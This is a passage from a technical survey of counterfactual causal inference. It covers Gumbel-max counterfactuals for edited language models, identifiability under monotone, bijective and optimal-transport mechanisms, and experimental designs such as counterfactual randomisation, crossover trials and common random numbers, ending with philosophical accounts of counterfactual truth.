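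Within these groups, a Gumbel-max model with shared noise correctly predicted one person's label from another's 79.9 per cent of the time on the test images. A model that ignored the first label was right 51.3 per cent of the time, and one that learned directly how people's labels go together was right 66 per cent of the time. Between groups, the Gumbel-max model assumed independent noise and was right 45.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the model that learned from pairs. Some of the apparent violations of stability may come from errors in the simple statistical models that estimated each person's inclinations. Still, stability held for some pairs and apparently failed for others, and the researchers needed data on both responses to tell which were which.

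### What a language model would have written

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word), turning the scores into probabilities, and drawing a token at random. Gumbel-max is a natural way to model this draw. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use it to ask how a particular sentence would have read if someone had altered the model first. They infer noise that could have produced each token of the original sentence, then run the altered model with the same noise, adding fresh noise if the new text is longer.

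They applied this to two models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, and to several common ways of altering a model. One edits a single fact, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Others shift the model's internal activity towards truthfulness or a different gender, or train it to follow instructions. For each alteration, they took 500 continuations of the openings of random Wikipedia sentences. These openings are unrelated to the targets of the alterations, so a precise alteration should leave the continuations unchanged. Fact editing came closest, but the new text still differed from the old by 10 to 15 per cent, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. A single changed token alters the context for every later one, so small differences accumulate.

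They also took 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. The edited model's counterfactual versions put it in Rome 54.6 per cent of the time and kept it in Paris the rest of the time. Other details changed too. For example, one original sentence dated the museum's founding to 1308, but in the counterfactual version a pope founded it in 1108.

If an alteration left all the probabilities unchanged, Gumbel-max would reproduce the original text exactly, so any difference proves that the alteration changed some probabilities. How much of the text changes also depends on the coupling. Ravfogel and colleagues report that a parallel study by Chatzi and colleagues found that Gumbel-max kept the text closer to the original than the interval method did. The 10 to 15 per cent therefore depends partly on the alteration and partly on the coupling.

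Ravfogel and colleagues offer a justification for Gumbel noise based on a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He supposed that when people compare options, each option has a fixed value plus a random fluctuation, and people choose the one with the highest total. If the fluctuations are independent and all have the same distribution, and there are more than two options, then only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities for every set of scores. The condition has to cover every set because with three equal scores, any distribution gives each option a probability of one third. The proof rests on a theorem that Yellott published in 1977.

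The theorem doesn't show that the premise is true of language models, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. They call the choice "an appeal to precedent", based on Thurstone's role in research on human decisions, and add that Gumbel-max is simple, familiar and stable. Thurstone, however, used normally distributed fluctuations. The probabilities also don't require each token to have its own independent noise, because the interval method produces the same probabilities using one random number for all tokens.

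Because Gumbel-max gives every option independent noise, its counterfactuals also depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose that half of all patients die on treatment A and half on treatment B, and that the survivors go home after A and to a nursing home after B. If the outcomes are "lives" and "dies", Gumbel-max implies that the choice of treatment makes no difference to anyone's survival. If the outcomes are "dies", "goes home" and "goes to a nursing home", it implies that a third of the patients who died on A would have lived on B. The nursing home has its own noise term, which has no effect under A, but under B it exceeds the noise term for death in some of these patients. The three-outcome model therefore violates stability when we merge the two kinds of survival.

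For tokens, the same thing can happen when an edited model replaces one word with a synonym. Economists have long made a related objection to the choice rule behind Yellott's theorem, because painting half of a city's red buses blue should not persuade car drivers to take the bus. For a language model, the program that draws the tokens is a better guide to the counterfactual than Thurstone's model, because it is the mechanism that produced the text. Someone who kept its random numbers could run the altered model on them.

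## Monotone and bijective mechanisms for continuous outcomes

Gumbel-max models give every category its own noise term. For a continuous outcome, such as blood pressure, researchers often assume instead a single noise variable that corresponds one to one with the outcome for each setting of the causes. Such a mechanism is called bijective. Abduction then leaves no uncertainty about the noise, so the counterfactual outcome is a single number.

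Many familiar models are bijective, including the average-plus-noise model from the earlier dose example. In another bijective model, the causes also set the spread, so the same noise moves some patients further from the average than others. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals if and only if one can be turned into the other by relabelling the noise in the same way for every setting of the causes. Relabelling is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which changes the numbers but not the temperatures. Two models that fit the same data can fail this condition.

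### A shift and a mirror

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give a simple pair of such models. X is a fair coin, and U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of X. In both models, Y = U when X = 1. When X = 0, Y = U − 1 in the shift model and Y = −U in the mirror model.

Both models are Markovian and bijective. In both, Y is uniform between −1 and 0 when X = 0, and uniform between 0 and 1 when X = 1, so they agree on all data and all experiments. For a unit with X = 0 and Y = −0.2, U must be 0.8 in the shift model, so Y would have been 0.8 under X = 1. In the mirror model U must be 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2. To turn one model into the other, we have to keep U when X = 1 and replace it with 1 − U when X = 0, so the relabelling depends on X.

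Some researchers train neural networks to reproduce each variable from its causes and then treat the networks as mechanisms. This is risky because both models in the pair fit an infinite data set perfectly, so training could end at either one.

### Keeping one's rank

The mirror model is possible because its outcome increases with the noise when X = 1 and decreases when X = 0. Suppose we rule this out by assuming that the outcome strictly increases with the noise for every setting of the causes, and that the noise is independent of the causes. (In the binary case, monotonicity was about raising the cause. Here it is about raising the noise.)

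Let F_x(y) be the share of outcomes at or below y when X = x. A unit with noise u has the outcome f(x, u), and

F_x(f(x, u)) = P(f(x, U) ≤ f(x, u) | X = x) = P(U ≤ u | X = x) = P(U ≤ u).

The second step uses the assumption that f increases with the noise, and the third uses independence. The result does not contain x, so a unit at the 80th percentile under one treatment is at the 80th percentile under every other. If we observe y under x, the outcome under x′ would have been

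y′ = F_{x′}⁻¹(F_x(y)),

which requires only the two distributions. Lu and colleagues published a theorem of this kind in 2020, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give another proof. The formula also holds if the outcome decreases with the noise for every setting. If the direction differs between x and x′, as in the mirror model, we have to replace F_x(y) by 1 − F_x(y).

Suppose that health scores are normally distributed, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 without treatment, and mean 60 and standard deviation 5 with it. An untreated patient scored 65, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If she keeps her rank, she would have scored 60 + 1.5 × 5 = 67.5 with treatment. Other couplings fit the same trial:

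| Rank with treatment | Her score with treatment | Patients whom the treatment makes worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Same as without | 67.5 | 2% |
| Unrelated | 60 on average | 19% |
| Reversed | 52.5 | 25% |

Even if everyone keeps their rank, the treatment harms patients who would have scored above 70 without it, because it narrows the gap between them and the average. So a treatment can harm some people even when the mechanism is monotone in the noise.

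### Hidden common causes

In ordinary records, the noise is often not independent of the cause. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove two results for this case.

One approach uses an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the cause, such as a randomised offer of a treatment that patients may refuse. The mechanism must still be strictly monotone and must also be smooth. The cause takes finitely many values, and the instrument must take at least as many. The instrument must also influence the cause at every level of the noise. If the noise is frailty, and the offer and treatment are both yes-or-no, the offer must change the share of people who take the treatment among the frailest patients, the fittest, and everyone in between.

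The other result does not require monotonicity. It requires a measured variable Z such that noise and cause are independent among units with the same Z, and the distribution of the noise must vary enough with Z. Suppose that Z is smoking, that smokers tend to have low noise values, and that the shift model is true. If we interpret the records with the mirror model, smokers appear to have low noise when X = 1 and high noise when X = 0. This contradicts the assumption that noise and cause are independent among smokers, so we can reject the mirror model.

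This argument works only if smoking does not appear in the outcome's equation. If smoking could also change how the noise affects the outcome, a rival model could reverse the noise separately for smokers and non-smokers, and both models would again fit the records.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested their methods on two tasks with known answers. In one, the noise is the shape of an ellipse, the cause is an angle, and the outcome is the point on the ellipse at that angle. Given one point and its angle, the program has to draw the whole ellipse. Their method, using a variable like Z, had an average error of 1 per cent. Two networks that ignored the causal structure had errors above 6,500 per cent.

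The other task was a simulation of video streaming. A service chooses the quality of each few-second segment of video, and the download speed depends on this choice and on the network's unseen capacity. The program estimates what the speed would have been at a different quality. The table gives its squared error as a percentage of the error of a standard simulator, which assumes that quality doesn't affect speed.

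| How the service chose the quality | Error |
|---|---|
| Sometimes at random, using only those choices | 4.1% |
| By one of ten algorithms, assigned at random (instrument) | 10.0% |
| By an algorithm that looks only at the viewer's buffer (Z) | 10.4% |
| By one of two such algorithms, assigned at random (both) | 6.4% |

The third figure varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Streaming suits these methods unusually well, because the result depends on a single hidden number and more capacity always means a faster download. The experiment shows that the methods can estimate a monotone mechanism when there is one.

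### Relabelling the noise of a whole model

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, extend the relabelling condition from one mechanism to a complete model. They call two models exogenously isomorphic if a one-to-one correspondence between their noise variables preserves the probabilities, and corresponding noise values give the same result in every equation, whatever the values of the causes. They prove that such models agree on every counterfactual.

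They also give a class of models for which this works. In a triangular monotonic model, the variables have a causal order, and each depends only on earlier variables and its own noise. Each variable strictly increases or strictly decreases with its noise, and the direction is the same whatever values the earlier variables take. If we know the order and the noise variables are independent, the observational distribution determines every counterfactual. The theorem extends the one-variable result to questions about all the variables together and to variables that are lists of numbers.

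Monotonicity fails in some physical systems. For example, the same small disturbance may push an object one way or the other, depending on how a robot's hand touches it. In a May 2026 preprint, *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, Tan, Chen and Du keep the triangular structure but let the direction change with the causes. Instead of monotonicity, they assume that each mechanism is bijective and that any other model with the same causal order and observational distribution differs only by a relabelling that does not depend on the causes. They prove that under these assumptions the models are exogenously isomorphic, so every counterfactual has a single value.

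The second assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion. Taken literally, it covers all possible rivals, and hardly any mechanism with continuous noise meets it. We can always build a rival by reversing the noise for some settings of the causes, as the mirror model does. Tan and colleagues give an example in which Y is either U or U times the sign of X, and U is normally distributed. The two versions fit the same data, but for a unit with X = 1 and Y = y, the first predicts y under X = −1 and the second predicts −y. To use the theorem, a researcher first has to limit which rivals count, and this limit then rules out rivals as monotonicity did before.

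Tan and colleagues also built a learning program, CausalInverter, based on this idea. On artificial data where the direction changed abruptly, its error was 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for a monotone model, and it got the direction right about 98 per cent of the time. But a quarter of these tests used normal noise, and their own example shows that observational data cannot reveal the direction in that case. For those tests, the program must have got the direction from its built-in structure or some other source.

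In a simulated door-opening task, CausalInverter correctly predicted in all 32 test cases whether a different action would have succeeded, as did two ordinary neural networks. Over three repetitions, CausalInverter averaged 96 per cent, compared with 71 and 55 per cent for two competing methods. In a simulated pushing task, where direction changes mattered less, a simple linear model scored 75 per cent and CausalInverter 56.

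### Outcomes with several dimensions

One patient may have lower blood pressure than another but a higher weight, so patients with two measured outcomes have no natural ranking to keep. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman show that this can leave the counterfactuals undetermined. If the noise is two independent standard normal variables, rotating it doesn't change its distribution. Rotating the noise before applying the equation, but only for some settings of the causes, therefore changes the counterfactuals without changing the distribution of the data.

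Suppose that we scale two measurements to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 both with and without treatment, and that their correlation is 0 without treatment and 0.8 with it. An untreated patient has a value of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Here are three rules for what she would have had with treatment:

| Rule | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her rank on the first, then on the second among patients with the same first value | 1.00 | 0.80 |
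| The same, starting with the second | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Optimal transport | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The first two rules are versions of Knothe–Rosenblatt transport. Chen and Du's triangular models use this transport, so they need an order for the measurements. The order is clear if one measurement causes the other, but it is arbitrary for the pixels of an image.

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another using the map that minimizes the average squared distance points move, which doesn't require the points to have an order. In 1991 Brenier proved that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one such map exists, and that it is monotone in a broader sense. If we draw an arrow from one point to another before the move, and again between the same two points after it, the two arrows are never more than 90 degrees apart. In one dimension, this means that everyone keeps their rank.

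*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) uses such a map as the mechanism that turns noise into outcomes. It proves that, for a given noise distribution, the map is unique if the noise is independent of the causes and the distributions are well behaved. The choice of noise distribution made no difference in one dimension, but in two dimensions both that choice and the units of measurement affect the answer. If we recorded the first measurement in a unit half as large and kept the same noise, the answer in the old units would change from 0.89 and 0.45 to 0.96 and 0.59.

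De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also state that the map from a patient's actual outcome to her counterfactual one is monotone whenever the mechanism is. This is true in one dimension but can fail in two. The map goes back from the actual outcome to the noise and then forward to the counterfactual outcome. Each step turns the vector between two patients' values by at most 90 degrees, but the two steps together can turn it by more than 90 degrees.

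*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) leaves out the noise and couples the two outcome distributions directly. It argues that a coupling should be intuitively justifiable and easy to compute, and favours optimal transport on both grounds. De Lara notes that this approach has been criticised for ignoring the causal order and algebraic constraints. A structural causal model, for example, must give the same answer whether we go from a dose of 4 to a dose of 8 directly or through 6, but separate optimal transports for each pair of doses may not when the outcome has several dimensions. Using a common noise variable, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

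If nobody can prove that a model's counterfactuals are unique, one can still look for a rival model. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman train a second network to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactuals as much as possible. For a mechanism that satisfies the one-dimensional theorem, the fit worsened as soon as they encouraged disagreement. For a two-dimensional outcome, the networks' counterfactuals could differ by about as much as the typical effect of changing the cause, with little loss of fit. Finding a rival shows that the counterfactuals are not unique, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that they are, because the search covers only the kinds of network the researcher allows.

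### The curvature sensitivity model

The noise may have more than one dimension even when the outcome is a single number. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, object that cancer, for example, has many hidden causes, including genes, nutrition and exposure to hazards.

With two hidden factors, we can picture each patient as a point on a square map. Contour lines connect patients who would have the same outcome without treatment, and a second set of lines does the same for the outcome with treatment. If we observe an untreated patient's outcome, we know which line of the first set she is on, but not where on it. Her expected outcome with treatment is an average along that line. If the two sets of lines coincide, everyone on her line has the same outcome with treatment, so there is a single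 answer. But the second set can bend so that almost everyone on her line has nearly the best possible outcome with treatment, or nearly the worst. Melnychuk and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden factors, the expected outcome can lie anywhere in the range of treated outcomes, however smooth the mechanism is.

Their remedy is to limit how sharply the lines can bend. A higher limit allows a wider range of answers, and with no limit the range again covers everything. Even a limit of zero, which allows only straight lines, generally leaves an interval, so a single answer requires a further assumption. Straight lines can run in parallel, which gives the rank-preserving answer or its reverse. They can also cross at right angles, so that one factor determines the outcome without treatment and the other the outcome with treatment. For the patient who scored 65 without treatment, their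 formula for straight lines gives an expected score with treatment between about 51.9 and 68.1 (ignoring the far tails of the normal distributions, because the theorem assumes a bounded range).

Melnychuk and colleagues interpret the curvature limit as the degree of non-linearity between the outcome and the hidden factors that interact with the treatment. A doctor would probably struggle to put a number on this. They also acknowledge that computing the exact range for a given limit is infeasible. Their neural network instead penalises curvature, with a weight whose exact relation to the limit is unknown. On artificial data with several peaks, its range was sometimes too narrow. The method is better for showing how quickly an answer becomes uncertain as we relax the assumptions than for producing an interval that a doctor could rely on.

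### Would the healthiest treated patient also be the healthiest untreated?

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, assume that people keep their rank across treatments and show that this is no stronger than assuming a strictly monotone mechanism with the same noise under each treatment. A doctor can judge the rank assumption more easily because it is about patients rather than an equation.

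Rank preservation is plausible when one hidden factor matters much more than the others and the treatment acts on everyone in a similar way, as with network capacity and download speed. It is doubtful when the treatment interacts with a trait that hardly matters otherwise. For example, a penicillin allergy does not affect someone who never takes the drug, so the patient who is healthiest untreated could be among the worst off after a dose. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues value rank preservation partly for fairness, because it stops an intervention from reversing the order of two people. Fairness may be a good reason to want a treatment to preserve ranks, but it is not evidence that the treatment does.

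A randomised trial can refute the assumption that everyone keeps their rank. If it holds, the bottom tenth of the treated and the bottom tenth of the untreated are the same kind of people, so any characteristic recorded before treatment should be about equally common in both. Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to a drug, and the allergic patients who take it do worst. The bottom tenth of the treated will then be allergic patients, but only about one in ten of the bottom tenth of the untreated will be allergic. The comparison can only detect changes of rank that are related to something researchers measured.

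## Experimental designs that reach counterfactual quantities

An ordinary trial overrides each person's choice of treatment without recording what she would have chosen. It also gives each person one treatment, once, without separating its components. Experimenters who depart from this design can measure some counterfactual quantities directly, without assuming a monotone or Gumbel-max mechanism.

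### Recording a choice before overriding it

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two new slot machines. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines' lights blink half of the time. Sober gamblers pick machine 1 when the lights are off and machine 2 when they blink. Drunk gamblers do the opposite. The casino knows this and has fitted the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness. It sets the chances of winning as follows, where an asterisk marks the machine such a gambler picks:

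| | Sober, lights off | Sober, blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. By law, a machine must pay out at least 30 per cent of the time. Inspectors check this by sending random gamblers to random machines, and both machines pass with exactly 30 per cent. But gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15 per cent of the time, whichever machine they pick.

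Suppose someone stops each gambler just before she plays, writes down the machine she was about to use, and flips a coin to decide which one she plays. Gamblers who end up on the machine they intended to use win 15 per cent of the time, and those sent to the other machine win 45 per cent. The inspectors' 30 per cent is the average of the two. Each gambler should therefore play the machine she did not intend to use. Nobody could infer this from the inspection or the records alone, because the two machines look equally good in both.

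The 45 per cent is P(Y_x = 1 | X = x′), the chance of winning on machine x for people who would have chosen x′. With only two machines, the subtraction from the hospital example also gives this number. Half of the gamblers choose machine 1 and win 15 per cent of the time there, so the other half must win 45 per cent of the time on it for the average to be 30 per cent. With three machines, subtraction leaves two groups mixed together, as it did with three doses, but stopping the gamblers separates them. Suppose a third of gamblers choose each machine, and machine 1 pays out 30 per cent of the time in a trial and 15 per cent of the time to those who choose it. The other two groups would then win 37.5 per cent of the time on machine 1 on average, but one group might win 75 per cent of the time and the other never.

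In a second version of the casino, machine 1 has the higher win rate in the records (40 per cent against 15), but machine 2 has a slightly higher one in the trial (37.5 against 35). Switching is again better for every gambler and raises the average win rate to 45 per cent.

Bareinboim and colleagues also simulated programs that learn which machine to play in the first casino. Over 1,000 rounds, a standard learning program won about 150 fewer times than the best possible player, so it did no better than tossing a coin. A program that took the intended machine into account won about 11 fewer times than the best possible player, and one that also started from the casino's records won about 1 fewer.

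The design assumes that a gambler would have acted on the intention she reveals. If being stopped makes her change her mind, the experimenter records a different choice from the one she would have made.

### What an experimenter could sample in principle

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, ask how far designs like this can go. They call a counterfactual distribution realizable if an experimenter can draw samples from it, which means measuring all its variables on the same unit. She may do four things:

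- pick a unit at random from the population;
- read the value that a mechanism produces for that unit;
- randomise a variable in the usual way, which erases the unit's natural value;
- randomise the value of a variable that some of its direct effects receive, while keeping the unit's natural value and leaving the other effects alone.

The last of these is counterfactual randomisation, and the casino design is one example. The main restriction is that a unit can go through each mechanism only once. Even if an antidote reversed a drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so Raghavan and Bareinboim would treat her as a new unit.

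Counterfactual randomisation can also work by changing what a decision-maker sees. In one of their examples, a program issues speeding tickets from video footage, and auditors suspect that it penalises some car colours. Colour may also affect speed, because other drivers and pedestrians react to a red car. To isolate the direct effect, the auditors need to know whether the driver would get a ticket if the video showed a red car moving at the speed it would have had if it were blue, which is a nested counterfactual. They can't use the mediation formula, because obstacles on the road may affect both the speed and the video. Instead, they can take footage of a blue car, recolour the car red, and run the program. This creates the combination directly, so they don't need to assume cross-world independence.

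To check whether a distribution is realizable, we list each variable in the question and everything that influences it, along with the setting under which we need each one. If the experimenter can separately randomise the value that each direct effect of a variable receives, the distribution is realizable exactly when no variable appears under two different settings. The speeding question passes because we need the speed only for a blue car and the ticket decision only for red footage. The question of whether a gambler who lost on machine 1 would have won on machine 2 fails because we need her result on both machines. Questions about q in the 70/50 trial fail for the same reason.

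An experimenter can give a variable two values at once if different mechanisms receive them. Suppose a college uses one program to decide on admission and another to decide on scholarships, and both read a CV in which only the name indicates the applicant's race. The college can send the same CV to the two programs under different names and measure how often they admit an applicant under one name and refuse her a scholarship under the other. In 1,000 simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained the programs to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary experiments. In nearly half, the share of applicants admitted but refused a scholarship still changed by more than 5 percentage points when only the scholarship program saw a different race. Programs trained directly on this counterfactual measure nearly always kept the change within 5 points. The design would fail if both programs worked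 from a single summary of the CV, because the mechanism that writes the summary would need to receive both names.

Several such measurements can be combined. In another example, someone wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her moods. She stays within her limit on 65 per cent of days if she follows her inclination to use her phone or her computer, and on 70 per cent if she ignores it. The figure rises to 75 per cent if she notes her inclination and then picks the device that works best for people with that inclination. It rises to 80 per cent if she also logs in on a randomly chosen device to see which advertisements appear before deciding which device to use that day.

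In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if a distribution is not realizable even in principle, no amount of realizable data can identify it without further assumptions about the mechanisms. Such data can still narrow the range of possible values. Suppose a gambler chose machine 1 and lost. Their formula for the records and the inspection together puts the probability that she would have won on machine 2 between 0 and 71 per cent. Adding the results of stopping the gamblers narrows this to between 35 and 53 per cent. But with two machines, we can get the narrower range without stopping anyone, because it depends on a figure of 45 per cent that we can already find by subtraction. Their first formula leaves out this step. The extra data matter when there are three or more options.

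*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes a method for choosing the experiments that would most narrow the range of possible values for a causal effect. Its candidates include measuring the share of people who would develop diabetes if and only if they exercised. No trial can measure this share, so the method can exclude that candidate by giving it an infinite cost, though a researcher may still add the assumption that the share is zero.

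### Treating the same patient twice

Researchers can learn more if they are willing to treat a returning patient as the same unit. In a crossover trial, each participant receives both treatments in different periods, usually in random order. A single-patient (n-of-1) trial switches one person back and forth between treatments.

Suppose the 70/50 trial was about migraine, and each patient now takes the treatment for one attack and nothing for another. If each patient's noise variable has the same value in both attacks, we see both of her potential responses. The share of patients who recover only in the treated attack is then q, which is 20 per cent if the mechanism is monotone and 50 per cent at the other extreme.

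If the noise is redrawn for each attack, 35 per cent of patients (0.7 × 0.5) recover only in the treated attack and 15 per cent (0.3 × 0.5) only in the untreated one, whatever q is. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the noise stayed fixed would report that q is 0.35 and that the treatment harms 15 per cent of patients, even if it harms nobody.

Treating two of a patient's attacks in the same way helps to distinguish fixed noise from fresh noise. Fixed noise would give the same result both times, whereas with fresh noise 42 per cent of patients would recover from only one of the two attacks. Perfect agreement between the two results would be good evidence for fixed noise, though we would still have to assume that the noise had the same value during an untreated attack in between.

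Real patients are probably somewhere in the middle. In *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024) write the outcome in period k as Y_k = f(A_k, U, ε_k), where A_k is the treatment, U represents the patient's lasting characteristics, and ε_k is noise that affects only that period. They target the average effect of treatment for someone with this patient's U, which is the right quantity for deciding what she should take in future. But what would have happened in last Tuesday's attack also depends on that day's ε_k.

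If the gene from the earlier example is the only lasting difference between patients, a long series of attacks reveals each patient's recovery rates with and without treatment, even if nobody knows about the gene. The range for q then shrinks just as it does when researchers measure the gene. A carrier recovers 90 per cent of the time with treatment and 20 per cent without, so when she recovers from a treated attack, the probability that she would not have recovered without treatment is between 78 and 89 per cent. Repeated attacks can narrow this range further only if they reveal lasting differences among carriers.

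Few series of N-of-1 trials are that long. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* recommends a weighted average of the patient's own results and those of other patients, with more weight on her own as they accumulate. It also points out that a set of such trials can separate real differences in how patients respond to a treatment from other sources of variation.

These designs also need Holland's causal transience, meaning that the treatment in one period must not affect the outcome in the next. Researchers often leave a gap between periods to make this more plausible, as *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) notes. According to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, n-of-1 trials are largely limited to stable conditions and reversible effects. Its examples from kidney medicine include itching and treatment-resistant high blood pressure.

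A one-way crossover can sometimes help when the outcome is irreversible. In a vaccine trial, for instance, researchers can vaccinate the placebo group at the end and measure their immune responses to estimate how strongly they would have responded if vaccinated at the start. *Efficient Principally Stratified Treatment Effect Estimation in Crossover Studies* (Luedtke and Wu, 2017) analyses designs of this kind. The method assumes that each person's early and late responses would be equal, so it again holds noise fixed over time. It also gives no meaningful measurement for people who died or caught the disease before they could cross over.

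### Setting the parts of a treatment separately

Researchers can sometimes give one person parts of two treatments instead of both in full. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser's *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* discusses such designs. An ordinary trial gives patients all of a treatment's components or none, but a later trial with a modified treatment could separately set the component that acts through the mediator.

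*Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) applies this idea to ACTIV-2, a trial that included antibody treatments for COVID-19. The question is whether the antibodies keep people out of hospital by reducing the amount of virus or in some other way, such as by acting on the immune system. The resulting formula is the same as the mediation formula, so the estimate is the same, but it is now a prediction about a treatment that someone might one day make, such as an antibody with only the antiviral effect, instead of a claim about two worlds.

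In the knee replacement example, the mediation formula uses invented figures to predict that 60 per cent of patients would have a good quality of life if they had surgery but walked as they would without it. Suppose surgeons could perform an operation that did everything a knee replacement does except change the patient's walking speed. Carriers of the hypothetical gene would walk slowly and have bad scars. The gene would be an ordinary common cause of walking speed and quality of life within one arm of the trial, so the result could differ from 60 per cent. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) likewise says that existing data cannot verify its version of the assumption, but a trial with separate components could test it.

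Whether anyone could run such a trial depends on the treatment. Andrews and Didelez find it hard to think of a realistic change to knee surgery that would affect quality of life through walking speed alone, because every part of the operation probably affects how well people walk. The speeding example is easier because paint affects how the car drives and pixels affect the ticket program, so the auditors can set the two colours separately.

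Splitting AZT would not solve the recanting witness problem, because each patient either receives the component that causes pneumonia or doesn't. Splitting also cannot reveal q, because nobody both receives a component and goes without it.

### Replaying the random numbers

A patient can go through each mechanism only once, but software can run repeatedly. The auditors can run the ticket program on red and blue versions of the same footage and see both decisions. If the program uses random numbers, they can save the numbers from the first run and reuse them in the second.

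Epidemiologists simulate an epidemic with and without a vaccine, starting the random number generator from the same number, called the seed, in both runs. The generator then produces the same sequence each time. This is meant to make the runs differ only because of the vaccine, so that researchers need fewer runs to estimate its average effect. But Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) show in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that the same seed does not guarantee the same noise for each event.

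In their example, two people face separate risks of infection, and neither can infect the other. The program takes random numbers from the sequence in order. It uses one to determine whether person 1 gets infected and, if she does, another to set her incubation period. It then uses the next number to determine whether person 2 gets infected. Suppose that the sequence begins 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, that the infection risks are 50 per cent for person 1 and 40 per cent for person 2, and that a vaccine halves person 1's risk.

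- Without the vaccine, 0.3 is below 0.5, so person 1 gets infected. Her incubation period uses up 0.6. Person 2 gets 0.2, which is below 0.4, so he is infected too.
- With the vaccine, 0.3 is above 0.25, so person 1 stays healthy and needs no incubation period. Person 2 gets 0.6 and also stays healthy.

Comparing the runs, we would conclude that vaccinating person 1 saved person 2, although this cannot happen in the model. Buffalo and colleagues fix the problem by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection of person 2". Person 2 then gets the same random number in both runs. The original and corrected programs give the same infection probabilities in every scenario, so nobody could tell them apart by studying one scenario at a time.

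Labelling the events does not settle every counterfactual either, because the programmer also chooses how to turn a random number into an outcome. Here are two programs for the 70/50 trial, each of which draws one number between 0 and 1 per patient and reuses it:

| | Recovers with treatment if the number is | Recovers without treatment if the number is | Treated patients who recovered and would not have done so otherwise |
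|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | below 0.7 | below 0.5 | 29% |
| Program 2 | below 0.7 | 0.5 or above | 71% |

Rerunning either program with the same random numbers gives a definite answer for each simulated patient. The two programs' results correspond to the extremes of the earlier range. In the three-outcome example, replaying the random numbers would give 9.1 per cent if the program used Gumbel noise and could give 33.3 per cent if it used intervals.

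Sometimes it isn't obvious which events should share their noise. Suppose that a patient has an appointment with one nurse in the first run and with a different nurse in the second, because the first is off sick. Both nurses are infectious, and the risk of infection is 30 per cent with either. Buffalo and colleagues describe two reasonable ways to label the event:

- If the label refers to the appointment, the patient has the same luck with both nurses. If she was infected in the first run, she is infected in the second.
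- If the label refers to the pair of people, the second nurse brings a new random number, and a patient who was infected in the first run has a 30 per cent chance of infection in the second.

The appointment label makes sense if the model already includes everything about the nurses that matters for infection. The pair label allows for differences between the nurses that the model leaves out. Buffalo and colleagues think that in that case there is no valid answer to what would have happened to this patient with the other nurse. They regard the choice of label as an assumption that the modeller has to make and no software can make automatically.

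## Whether single-case counterfactuals have truth values in a chancy world

Buffalo and colleagues think there may be no valid answer to what would have happened to a patient with a different nurse. This claim is stronger than saying that nobody can find the answer. If some processes are truly chancy, the answer may not exist.

Suppose a fair coin was never tossed, and nothing beforehand fixes how a toss comes out. Is it true that the coin would have landed heads if tossed? In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek borrows two stories from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker to distinguish not knowing a fact from there being no fact to know. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and a thief runs off with it before they can look. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails. Neither has any evidence, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief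 takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Few people feel that one of them must be right in this case.

A structural causal model treats every case like the first story, because the noise gives a treated patient a definite Y_0 that nobody will ever observe. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2018) shows that models without loops correspond exactly to one subclass of the possible-world structures that philosophers use for counterfactuals. Philosophers disagree about whether all counterfactuals behave as they do in that subclass.

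### Stalnaker, Lewis and the closest world

A possible world is a complete way things might have been. Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the world most similar to ours in which A happens. He assumed that there is always exactly one such world. C either happens there or it doesn't, so for any A and C, either "if A had happened, C would have happened" or "if A had happened, C would not have happened" is true. This principle is called conditional excluded middle.

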